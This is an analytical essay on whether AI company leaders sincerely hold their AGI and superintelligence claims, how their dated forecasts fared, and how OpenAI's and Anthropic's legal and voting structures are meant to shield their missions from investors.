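Chakravorti (2026), a business dean at Tufts University, objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic counts harms only as possible costs to itself. Chakravorti keeps a register of 103 AI risks, compiled with the charity Oxfam. Its examples include a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud and a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on AI. Chakravorti found one passing mention of overreliance on AI in Anthropic's risk section and no mention of workers losing their skills.

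A prospectus exists to protect investors, so these omissions don't show that Anthropic is hiding anything. Several of the register's cases also have nothing to do with Anthropic's products. Chakravorti proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" in which the company would explain, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Delaware already requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people they affect, but they only have to send the report to stockholders. Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures so far describe its efforts rather than its results.

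### OpenAI and the changing use of "AGI"

OpenAI has not published an S-1, so a comparison of what it tells the public and what it tells investors has to rely on Altman's essays and on documents for private investors. In "Planning for AGI and Beyond" (February 2023), Altman described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans" and said that building it was OpenAI's goal. In "The Intelligence Age" (September 2024), he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Nine days later, OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion. Negotiations for a round that size take much longer than nine days, so the essay can't have persuaded most of the investors, though it may have helped to justify the price.

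In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was turning to superintelligence. Two weeks later, he told followers on social media that OpenAI had not built AGI and that they should cut their expectations a hundredfold. That August, he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term." The term had become less useful partly because models were already better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The shift to superintelligence also let OpenAI keep promising a major advance.

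OpenAI also had a contractual reason to be careful with the term "AGI". Microsoft's original licence excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved it. Announcing AGI could therefore have cut off Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, from OpenAI's best technology. In October 2025, the two companies agreed that an expert panel would have to verify any such announcement, and that Microsoft would keep rights to later models until 2032. "Superintelligence" carried no such obligations, and Meta and SpaceX have since put it in the names of their AI businesses.

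OpenAI once warned investors about AGI too, advising them in its investment agreement to treat their money "in the spirit of a donation" because nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. OpenAI's forecast of $350 billion in revenue for 2030 can't show whether the company privately doubts what Altman writes. The figure, about what Alphabet earned in 2024, looks modest beside his essays. But he wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and 3,000 days from then is December 2032, after the forecast ends. OpenAI can also revise private forecasts with little public embarrassment, as it did with its compute spending in 2026.

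### Meta's other use for the chips

Zuckerberg wrote in a public letter in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight." In October, he told shareholders on an earnings call that Meta should build computing capacity early in case superintelligence arrived soon. If it took longer, Meta could use the extra chips to improve its existing business, and at worst it would stop building for a while. In its annual report, Meta warned that AI might not improve its products or profits at all. Zuckerberg could speak fairly freely on the call because American law gives forecasts made there more protection than those in an IPO prospectus, provided the company includes suitable warnings.

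Meta's shares fell about 11% the day after it presented its spending plans. The fall was partly due to a large tax charge, but investors also disliked the plans, and the prospect of superintelligence evidently did not reassure them. Zuckerberg could go ahead anyway because he controls most of the votes and advertising revenue was paying for the chips. Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable second business that could use spare computing capacity, so they cannot reassure shareholders that it would not go to waste.

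## Testing whether the claims are sincere and whether they came true

When Altman or Amodei says that AI will soon outdo people at most work, we can ask whether he believes it, whether he gains from saying it, and whether it is true. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, an estate agent may earn a commission by convincing a buyer that house prices will rise, sincerely believe it, and still be wrong.

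Critics and defenders of the companies both confuse whether a claim is sincere with whether it will come true. AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) argues that placing AGI always on the horizon has a "market-preserving function", because it keeps investment flowing into chips and data centres. This may be right, but the claim would have the same effect on investment if AGI really were two years away. Defenders make the reverse mistake when they treat a founder's obvious conviction as evidence that the forecast will come true. Musk spent much of the past decade predicting, apparently in earnest, that Teslas would drive themselves within a year or two.

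### Beliefs older than the companies

If someone held a belief before it could earn them anything, money was probably not the reason they adopted it. Altman's 2015 blog posts are the best-known example. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), he wrote that an engineered virus was more certain to happen than a disaster caused by superhuman AI, but less likely to kill everyone. In the second post, reproduced with the first in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, he called on governments to regulate the technology. He thanked Amodei in particular for reading drafts. OpenAI did not yet exist, and Anthropic would not be founded for another six years.

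But Altman had a commercial interest in what he blogged about. He ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and in June 2015 he told a conference that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies." Galef (2015) reports in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* that he had recently invested in a company working on AI safety. He seems to have feared AI and seen a business opportunity in it at the same time.

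In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, when he co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" while at Google. That paper is about modest accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because its instructions didn't rule that out. It shows that Amodei cared about safety early, but not that he expected superintelligence soon.

Private emails are better evidence than essays because the writers weren't addressing the public. Musk's litigation against OpenAI made several public. In January 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to the other founders that they should become less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was still the right strategy for a while "for recruitment purposes." So Sutskever took the arrival of powerful AI for granted and regarded OpenAI's advertised openness as partly a hiring tactic.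 Hanna and Bender mention that he later led chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office. They tell the story to mock the idea of AGI, but the chants are hard to explain as a performance for investors.

The emails are less clear about Altman's motives. In September 2017, Sutskever asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" If a co-founder who worked with Altman every week couldn't tell, outsiders reading his essays are unlikely to do better. Even someone who sincerely feared AI in 2015 may now be repeating the same warnings because they are effective.

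### Agreement from people with less to gain

In 2023, hundreds of scientists and industry figures signed a statement that society should treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war. AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026) notes that the heads of the top American laboratories signed too. The academic signatures are better evidence of sincerity, because Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, had no AI company to promote, and Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak freely. When an Anthropic researcher warned of extinction in September 2026, other prominent researchers publicly agreed, including Paul Christiano, another co-author of the 2016 safety paper. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term."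 He is only partly independent, since he once worked at OpenAI.

Surveys cover more than the best-known researchers. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But researchers have been much more doubtful that AGI is close. The AI Now Institute cites a survey of nearly 500 researchers, run by the field's main American scientific association, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Independent experts thus give more support to the companies' claim that advanced AI is dangerous than to their claim that it is imminent, and only the claim that it is imminent does much to justify a valuation.

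This evidence can show that people hold these beliefs without being paid to, but not that the beliefs are correct, since independent experts make bad mistakes too. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, but AI did so in less than two years.

Opinion polls of the public are even weaker evidence. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), but many of them presumably got the idea from news stories about what AI executives say.

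### Staff who left

A resignation is more convincing evidence of sincerity than an interview because the person gives something up. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned about two months before Anthropic's shares began trading. Departing staff usually keep the shares they have already earned, so he probably gave up only future pay and shares.

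Daniel Kokotajlo risked more when he left OpenAI in 2024. The company asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused without knowing whether he would keep his shares, which he estimated made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists reported them, and he kept the shares.

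Such departures are strong evidence that some people inside the companies believe AI is becoming very powerful. They are weak evidence that their former bosses are sincere, and may even be evidence against it, since Coxon and Kokotajlo left because they thought the companies were behaving as if the danger weren't real. Departures also give a skewed picture of staff opinion, because engineers who think the claims are overblown have little reason to resign publicly. Some of these skeptics do speak when asked. *Inside the labs, the doom consensus cracks* (Linford, 2026) reports that staff at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind told the BBC that the extinction warnings were vague.

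### Companies that need investors and companies that don't

If the need for capital drives the claims, developers with wealthy parent companies should make more restrained claims than developers without them. Amodei and Hassabis provided a test case when they shared a stage at Davos in January 2026, while Anthropic was raising $30 billion and Google was funding DeepMind. The year before, Amodei had predicted models at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields by 2026 or 2027, and he now said this would not turn out to be far off. He said AI might be better than humans at everything in one to two years, "maybe a little longer than that." Hassabis kept to a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade and thought one or two ingredients might still be missing.

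The difference is in the direction the financial explanation predicts, but the two men were also forecasting different things. According to the transcript published by the World Economic Forum, Hassabis counts robotics as part of AGI and wants a system that can come up with a new scientific question, which he thinks is much harder than answering an existing one. Amodei attributed their disagreement to how soon AI would take over coding and then research, so that each model speeds up work on the next. He also said he wished Hassabis's slower timeline were right. Both rejected the idea that AI is a normal technology.

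The need to raise money does not explain Meta's claims well. Zuckerberg did not need outside money for his chips in 2025, yet his claim that superintelligence was in sight was bolder than any Hassabis has made. The claim was useful for recruiting, since Meta was offering some researchers pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million and needed to persuade them that its laboratory was serious. Altman is also a poor fit, since he told his followers to expect less even though he needed more outside money than anyone.

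In 2011, when DeepMind was a start-up funded by venture capital, Shane Legg, who co-founded it with Hassabis, wrote that he expected human-level AI around 2028. He has given much the same date ever since, including under Google's ownership. Fear of AI doesn't vary with the source of funding either. Neel Nanda, a researcher at DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Coxon's colleague at Anthropic gave about the same estimate.

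The comparison covers only a few executives, and even Alphabet now sells shares to pay for AI. It is still evidence against the simplest version of the financial theory, that companies talk about superintelligence because they couldn't pay their bills otherwise. It is consistent with a weaker version, that money affects how soon they say superintelligence will arrive.

### How investors select believers

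Investors can fill an industry with sincere believers through their choice of whom to fund. Suppose 10,000 people want to found an AI company, and 500 of them think AGI will arrive within ten years. Believers are more persuasive, so investors back 20% of them and 1% of everyone else. After one funding round, 100 believers and 95 others remain. If the same odds apply in the next round, about 20 believers and one other remain. Believers have gone from 5% of the original group to about 95% of the survivors without anyone lying.

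Hiring works the same way. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its reputation for responsible practices. People who find the mission silly are less likely to apply, so a chief executive will hear few objections from colleagues and may grow more certain without new evidence.

Sincerity therefore matters less to this debate than it seems to. When five chief executives agree that AGI is near, much of their agreement may come from how investors and boards chose them, so it shouldn't count as five independent opinions. The belief could still be true, because if investors were good judges of technology, they would select people who were right as well as persuasive.

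Doubters face selection too. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that language models can't reach human-level intelligence. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) describes a dispute in which he took the sceptical side. LeCun now runs a start-up developing an alternative to language models. Its investors, like Anthropic's, have a stake in the dispute, but they need him to be right about the weakness of language models.

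### Eight forecasts and what happened

Claims with deadlines can be checked against what happened, whatever the motives behind them. Two attempts to score AI forecasts reached almost opposite conclusions in autumn 2026. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that only one of five settled forecasts had come true, and it was made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears AI and doesn't sell it. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while nearly everyone else had expected slower progress than occurred. The table lists eight forecasts by company leaders.

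| Made | Forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change companies' output | Missed |
| Altman, February 2025 | An OpenAI model may be the best competitive programmer by the end of 2025 | Hit: that September, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the university world finals, and the best human team solved 11 |
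| Amodei, February 2025 | Models at Nobel laureate level across many fields by 2026 or 2027 | Open |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Missed |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within one to five years | Open, with no large effect on employment so far |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that can work out new insights will probably arrive in 2026 | Hit: AI solved famous open problems in mathematics |
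| Amodei, January 2026 | Models may do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months | Open until January 2027 |

The totals depend on who chooses the forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger collects "the loudest public predictions," which are more likely to be wild. Todd relies heavily on benchmark scores, which are easy to check and which AI companies work hard to raise. He also has a position to defend, having argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. Comparing the hits with the misses is more useful than counting them. Both of Altman's hits concern what a system can do in desk work or in a contest. Two of the three misses required many people or companies to change how they worked within a year.

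Amodei's forecast about code was far off for programmers worldwide, as Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) found when the deadline passed. He later made the much narrower claim that it had come true within Anthropic and at some other companies. That claim has some support, since at Davos he described Anthropic engineers who no longer wrote any code and only edited what the model produced.

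Todd's rule of thumb is that events company leaders predicted would happen in six months usually happened in six to eighteen. If Amodei's "one to two years" at Davos stretched by the same factor, AI would become better than humans at everything between January 2027 and January 2032, a range that overlaps with Hassabis's forecast. But the rule comes from short-range predictions about fairly narrow skills and may not hold for a prediction this broad.

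### What the models can do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time. Task length is the time skilled people take, and most of the tasks are in software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's first paper on the method, put the best models of March 2025 at about 50 minutes. The horizon had been doubling roughly every seven months, a pace that would have reached six hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks, and puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months.

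Progress in mathematics surprised people even more. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems whose answers a computer can check, the best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 40% a year later and 94% in September 2026. That month, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted something like this in July 2025, a prediction that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy."

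Forecasters have not always underestimated AI. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from Epoch AI, checked a survey in which the median respondent expected a FrontierMath score of 40% at the end of 2025. The actual score was 40.7%. The median forecast for a cybersecurity benchmark was 20 points too low. Some forecasters have also overcorrected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this "much too conservative" (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). METR's November figure is very close to her original prediction, though it is based on different tasks.

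Models remain much weaker where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its researchers found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is close to what Hassabis said at Davos, since designing a good test means working out what to ask, whereas mathematicians had already posed the Navier–Stokes question.

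Office work may be harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. By Naam's figures, the task length implied by OpenAI's data was about 12 minutes in September. Staff may give models some impossible tasks, which would make the models look worse than they are, and Anthropic has not released comparable data. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss, and the data come from companies that would benefit from showing a smaller one.

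Amodei's central prediction is that AI will speed up the development of better AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated in early November that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted some of the most important evidence. The estimate still changed the minds of Kokotajlo and his fellow forecasters, who work outside the companies. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. He and his colleagues now expect it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

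### What the economy has done so far

There is much less evidence of large economic effects. The economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, and called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large." Todd also finds no large effect on output or employment so far, as most forecasters had expected.

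In software, a large gain in AI capability can lead to a much smaller gain for customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. One possible reason is that writing code is only part of producing software. If coding makes up about 36% of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by 30% if design, testing and approval took as long as before. Even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. To get more, companies would have to automate or reorganise the other steps, which takes longer than installing a new model.

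The developers' own revenue is an exception. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion in July. Customers evidently think the products are worth paying for, but revenue measures what they pay, which may be more or less than what they gain.

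Amodei expects the wider effects to come late and then quickly. At Davos he said that workers had adapted when machines took over farming, and that there would be a lag this time too, but that AI would eventually improve faster than people could adjust. Hassabis expected new jobs to make up for lost ones over the next five years or so, and thought nobody could say what would happen after AGI. Slow effects so far are compatible with both views. Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs runs until May 2030. If young graduates are still finding office work at the usual rate by then, that forecast will have been wrong, even if the models became as capable as he predicted.

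## Legal structures meant to protect the mission from investors

If AI becomes as powerful as the companies predict, whoever controls a frontier developer will make decisions that affect billions of people who own no shares in it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both created legal structures to keep investors from making those decisions. These structures only work if someone has the power to use them and is willing to do so even when it costs money.

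### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit without investors. OpenAI worried that companies close to AGI would race each other and neglect safety, so it promised in the Charter to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

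Nobody outside OpenAI could enforce this promise, because OpenAI would judge whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, and no rival had a contract it could sue under. The promise also became much harder to keep. In 2018, keeping it would mainly have disappointed staff and donors, but by March 2026 investors had bought shares at a valuation of $852 billion and expected OpenAI to compete.

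By then the trigger was arguably close. Amodei, whose company presents itself as especially careful about safety, had said at Davos that AI might be better than humans at everything in one to two years. Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer included the promise. Altman wrote on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things," and that the solution was to share the technology widely so that no one had the ring. This is a reasonable objection to the old promise, since helping one developer finish first would concentrate power in that developer. But OpenAI dropped the promise at a time when it might have had to decide whether to keep it.

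### The 100-fold cap

In 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, because donations could not pay for the computing it wanted. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* justifies the cap on the grounds that unlimited returns might tempt the company to release something catastrophically dangerous.

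Suppose an investor paid $10 million for 1% of the company's profits, with total returns capped at $1 billion. The investor reaches the cap once the company has paid out $100 billion in total. If the company eventually pays out $1 trillion, the investor gets $1 billion instead of $10 billion, and the nonprofit gets the other $9 billion. If it pays out only $50 billion, the investor gets $500 million and the cap has no effect.

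The cap thus determined who would own the proceeds of an enormous success. Until their returns reached the cap, investors had the same reason as any others to want products released early. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI planned to raise the caps by 20% a year from 2025, which would turn a 100-fold cap into a 619-fold one after ten years. OpenAI instead abolished the caps in 2025, before it had made any profit.

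### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit's board had the much stronger power to dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft had no vote and learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. About 95% of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Sutskever, who had voted to remove him. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. Many employees had money at stake, because the venture firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead without him. If the staff had left, the directors would have controlled a company with almost nobody to run it,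 while Microsoft would have had the staff as well as the data centres and the licence to OpenAI's models that it already held. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The directors do not seem to have been trying to block a profitable product. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and that concerns about safety, finances or the pace of development had not driven their decision. Helen Toner, a director who left, later said that Altman had withheld information for years and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter. The directors had an undisputed legal right to act but could not make their decision last. A board that wanted to stop a dangerous but lucrative release would face the same threat from staff, many of whom own shares and would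 lose money too.

### What the nonprofit kept in 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to become a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control. In March 2025, investors agreed to a $40 billion funding round that could shrink to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

A charity cannot give its assets to private owners. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, can sue to prevent that. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that its nonprofit would keep control, and it completed the restructuring on those terms in October. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. It also received about 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more if the share price rises more than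 tenfold after 15 years.

In return, investors got ordinary shares with no cap. OpenAI has never published the total investors could have earned under the old caps, but suppose it was $1 trillion and investors were entitled to be paid first. The table shows what the nonprofit would get in each case, ignoring its right to extra shares and any later dilution.

| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's portion under the caps | Foundation's portion with 26% |
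|---|---|---|
| $500bn | $0 | $130bn |
| $2tn | $1tn | $520bn |
| $10tn | $9tn | $2.6tn |

On these assumptions, the foundation is better off with its shares as long as OpenAI pays out less than about $1.35 trillion. It gave up the most if OpenAI becomes hugely successful, which is the outcome OpenAI says it is working towards and the one it designed the cap for.

The attorneys general also set conditions for safety. When the company's directors decide on safety or security, they must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' returns. If delaying a model by a month would cost $1 billion, the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh that loss against the danger, but OpenAI's directors are not allowed to. A safety committee of the foundation can also halt a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but is only an observer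 on the company's board.

These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's public benefit duty, but they depend on the directors recognising that a question is about safety. At first, the same people held nearly all the seats on the boards of the foundation and the company, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves. The attorneys general gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who did not also sit on the company's board.

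The directors' duty also depends on how OpenAI words its mission. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company removed the word "safely" when it restructured. The safety conditions partly offset this, because state officials can enforce them whatever the mission statement contains. Those officials also helped to preserve the nonprofit's control when OpenAI had planned to end it, which makes them the most effective outside check on the company so far.

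### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued the company, Altman and Brockman, alleging that they had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit. He also sued Microsoft for helping them. OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's foundation, Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR. Musk also wanted Altman and Brockman dismissed and the for-profit company dismantled. He owned a competing AI developer, so he would have gained from all of these outcomes.

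The trial ended on 18 May 2026 without a ruling on Musk's main complaint. A nine-person advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, which may make an appeal difficult. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) notes that the jurors answered questions only about the time limit. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

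The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors. OpenAI changed over several years, in steps that each looked like a way of paying for the original mission. A donor who sues after the first step may have little harm to show, but waiting until the change is obvious may mean missing the deadline to sue.

### When AGI was a contract term

To protect its mission, OpenAI also excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence, so that no investor would own the most powerful technology. But declaring AGI would have deprived Microsoft of very valuable rights, so the two companies kept renegotiating what the term meant and what a declaration would change.

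| Agreement | Test for AGI | What would happen once OpenAI met it |
|---|---|---|
| Original licence, 2019 | A decision by OpenAI's board | Microsoft would get no rights to the AGI or anything after it |
| 2023, as leaked | Systems able to generate about $100bn in profit | Microsoft would lose access to later technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's declaration, verified by an expert panel | Revenue sharing would end, but Microsoft would keep its model rights until 2032 |
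| April 2026 | None for revenue sharing | Revenue sharing runs until 2030 whatever OpenAI builds |

Based on OpenAI's forecasts, Microsoft's 20% share of its revenue would be about $7 billion in 2026 and $70 billion in 2030. Under the October 2025 terms, this gave OpenAI a large financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft an equally large reason to dispute it, so they needed an outside panel.

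The $100 billion in the leaked definition was roughly the maximum profit that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, could earn under their caps. The original clause was meant to keep AGI out of investors' hands. Under the leaked definition, OpenAI could not have invoked the clause until its systems could generate enough profit to pay those investors in full, however intelligent the systems were.

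OpenAI never declared AGI, so the clause never took anything away from Microsoft. It may have helped OpenAI in negotiations, since Microsoft could not be sure how long its access would last. It also gave OpenAI's managers a reason to be careful about research. Wired reported in June 2025 that an unpublished OpenAI paper on how to grade AI's abilities could complicate the talks with Microsoft. In April 2026 the two companies settled the revenue share with a fixed date and a limit on the total, which accountants and courts can apply much more easily than a definition of AGI.

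### Anthropic's directors and the trust that elects them

Anthropic has always been a for-profit company. As a public benefit corporation, it must also consider the people it affects, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue if it fails to. In a listed company, they must hold 2% of the shares or about $2 million of stock, whichever is less. In practice, the law mostly protects directors who choose to give up profit, but does not force them to. Before the IPO, Axios suggested that this freedom might lead some investors to pay less for the shares.

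The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to ensure that the directors use this freedom. Anthropic created a special class of stock for it in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the trust has five trustees, whose lack of a financial interest in the company lets them balance the public's interests against shareholders'. The trust elects four of the seven directors and can remove them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, so trustees who disliked a product would have to act through the directors they had chosen.

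The trust has not always used even this power fully. One of its four directors resigned in May 2026, and by early October the trust had not replaced him. That left three trust directors and three others, including Dario Amodei, who could break ties as chief executive. The trust's directors therefore could not outvote the other three. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked this out from the company's certificate of incorporation and urged the trust to fill the seat.

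The trustees' backgrounds also affect how they are likely to use their power. In October the four were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. These trustees might be quick to notice a conflict of interest but would probably depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model was dangerous. They can at least comment publicly, since Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to repeat every year, ends with a commentary from the trust.

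It is harder to find out who can change the trust's powers. Lawyers who had worked on the trust explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could check the trustees, and that the required majority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. They called the trust "a kind of modest experiment." A few days before the S-1 became public, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, criticized Anthropic for still not disclosing the trust's terms. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust.

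### One share with 50.1% of the votes

Anthropic's S-1 also sets out protection for its founders that takes effect when the company goes public. The filing provides for five classes of stock, three of which carry votes but no right to profits.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
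| F | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote, from a single share |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors, from a single share |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Strategic partners and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them |

The founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of them can therefore determine the result of a general shareholder vote. This includes the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. If the founders cannot reach a majority, their votes divide in the same proportions as the public's.

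Each of Anthropic's seven founders also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Together they hold about 9% of the company. All have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with under 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the general vote. Lichtenberg reports that each could give away as much as 98% without losing their voting power.

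Their control has no fixed end date, but it lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days. Near the end, two people could therefore direct a majority of the votes. A founder loses membership by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being expelled for cause, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report on a September draft of the filing. The report also mentions founders' "successors" as counting towards the minimum. If they do, the arrangement could outlast the founders.

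After it ends, the board will split into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, which companies have long used as a defense against hostile takeovers. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that even if someone with no interest in the mission acquired the trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

### Whom Anthropic's structure protects

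Without special shares, a listed AI company is vulnerable to investors who want it to take more risks. An activist fund could buy a large stake, win seats on the board, cut research that brings in no revenue, and sell its shares after the price had risen. The damage to safety might not become apparent for years. Anthropic's founders can defeat such a fund in any general vote, and the trust's directors can outvote the fund's allies on the board. The founders' pledge also weakens, but does not remove, their own motive to raise the share price. A $10 fall costs each of them $2.4 billion today, but would cost $480 million once they had given away 80% of their shares.

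Anthropic warned buyers in its filing that it may make decisions that reduce the value of their shares. It says, for example, that it chose not to develop "commercially attractive" image and video generators so that it could save computing power for research and safety. It also limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities. In early 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk. These decisions cost Anthropic sales, but there is no public evidence that the trust or the public benefit duty forced its managers to make any of them. The decision not to develop image and video generators also made business sense, because Anthropic sells mostly to other companies and was short of chips.

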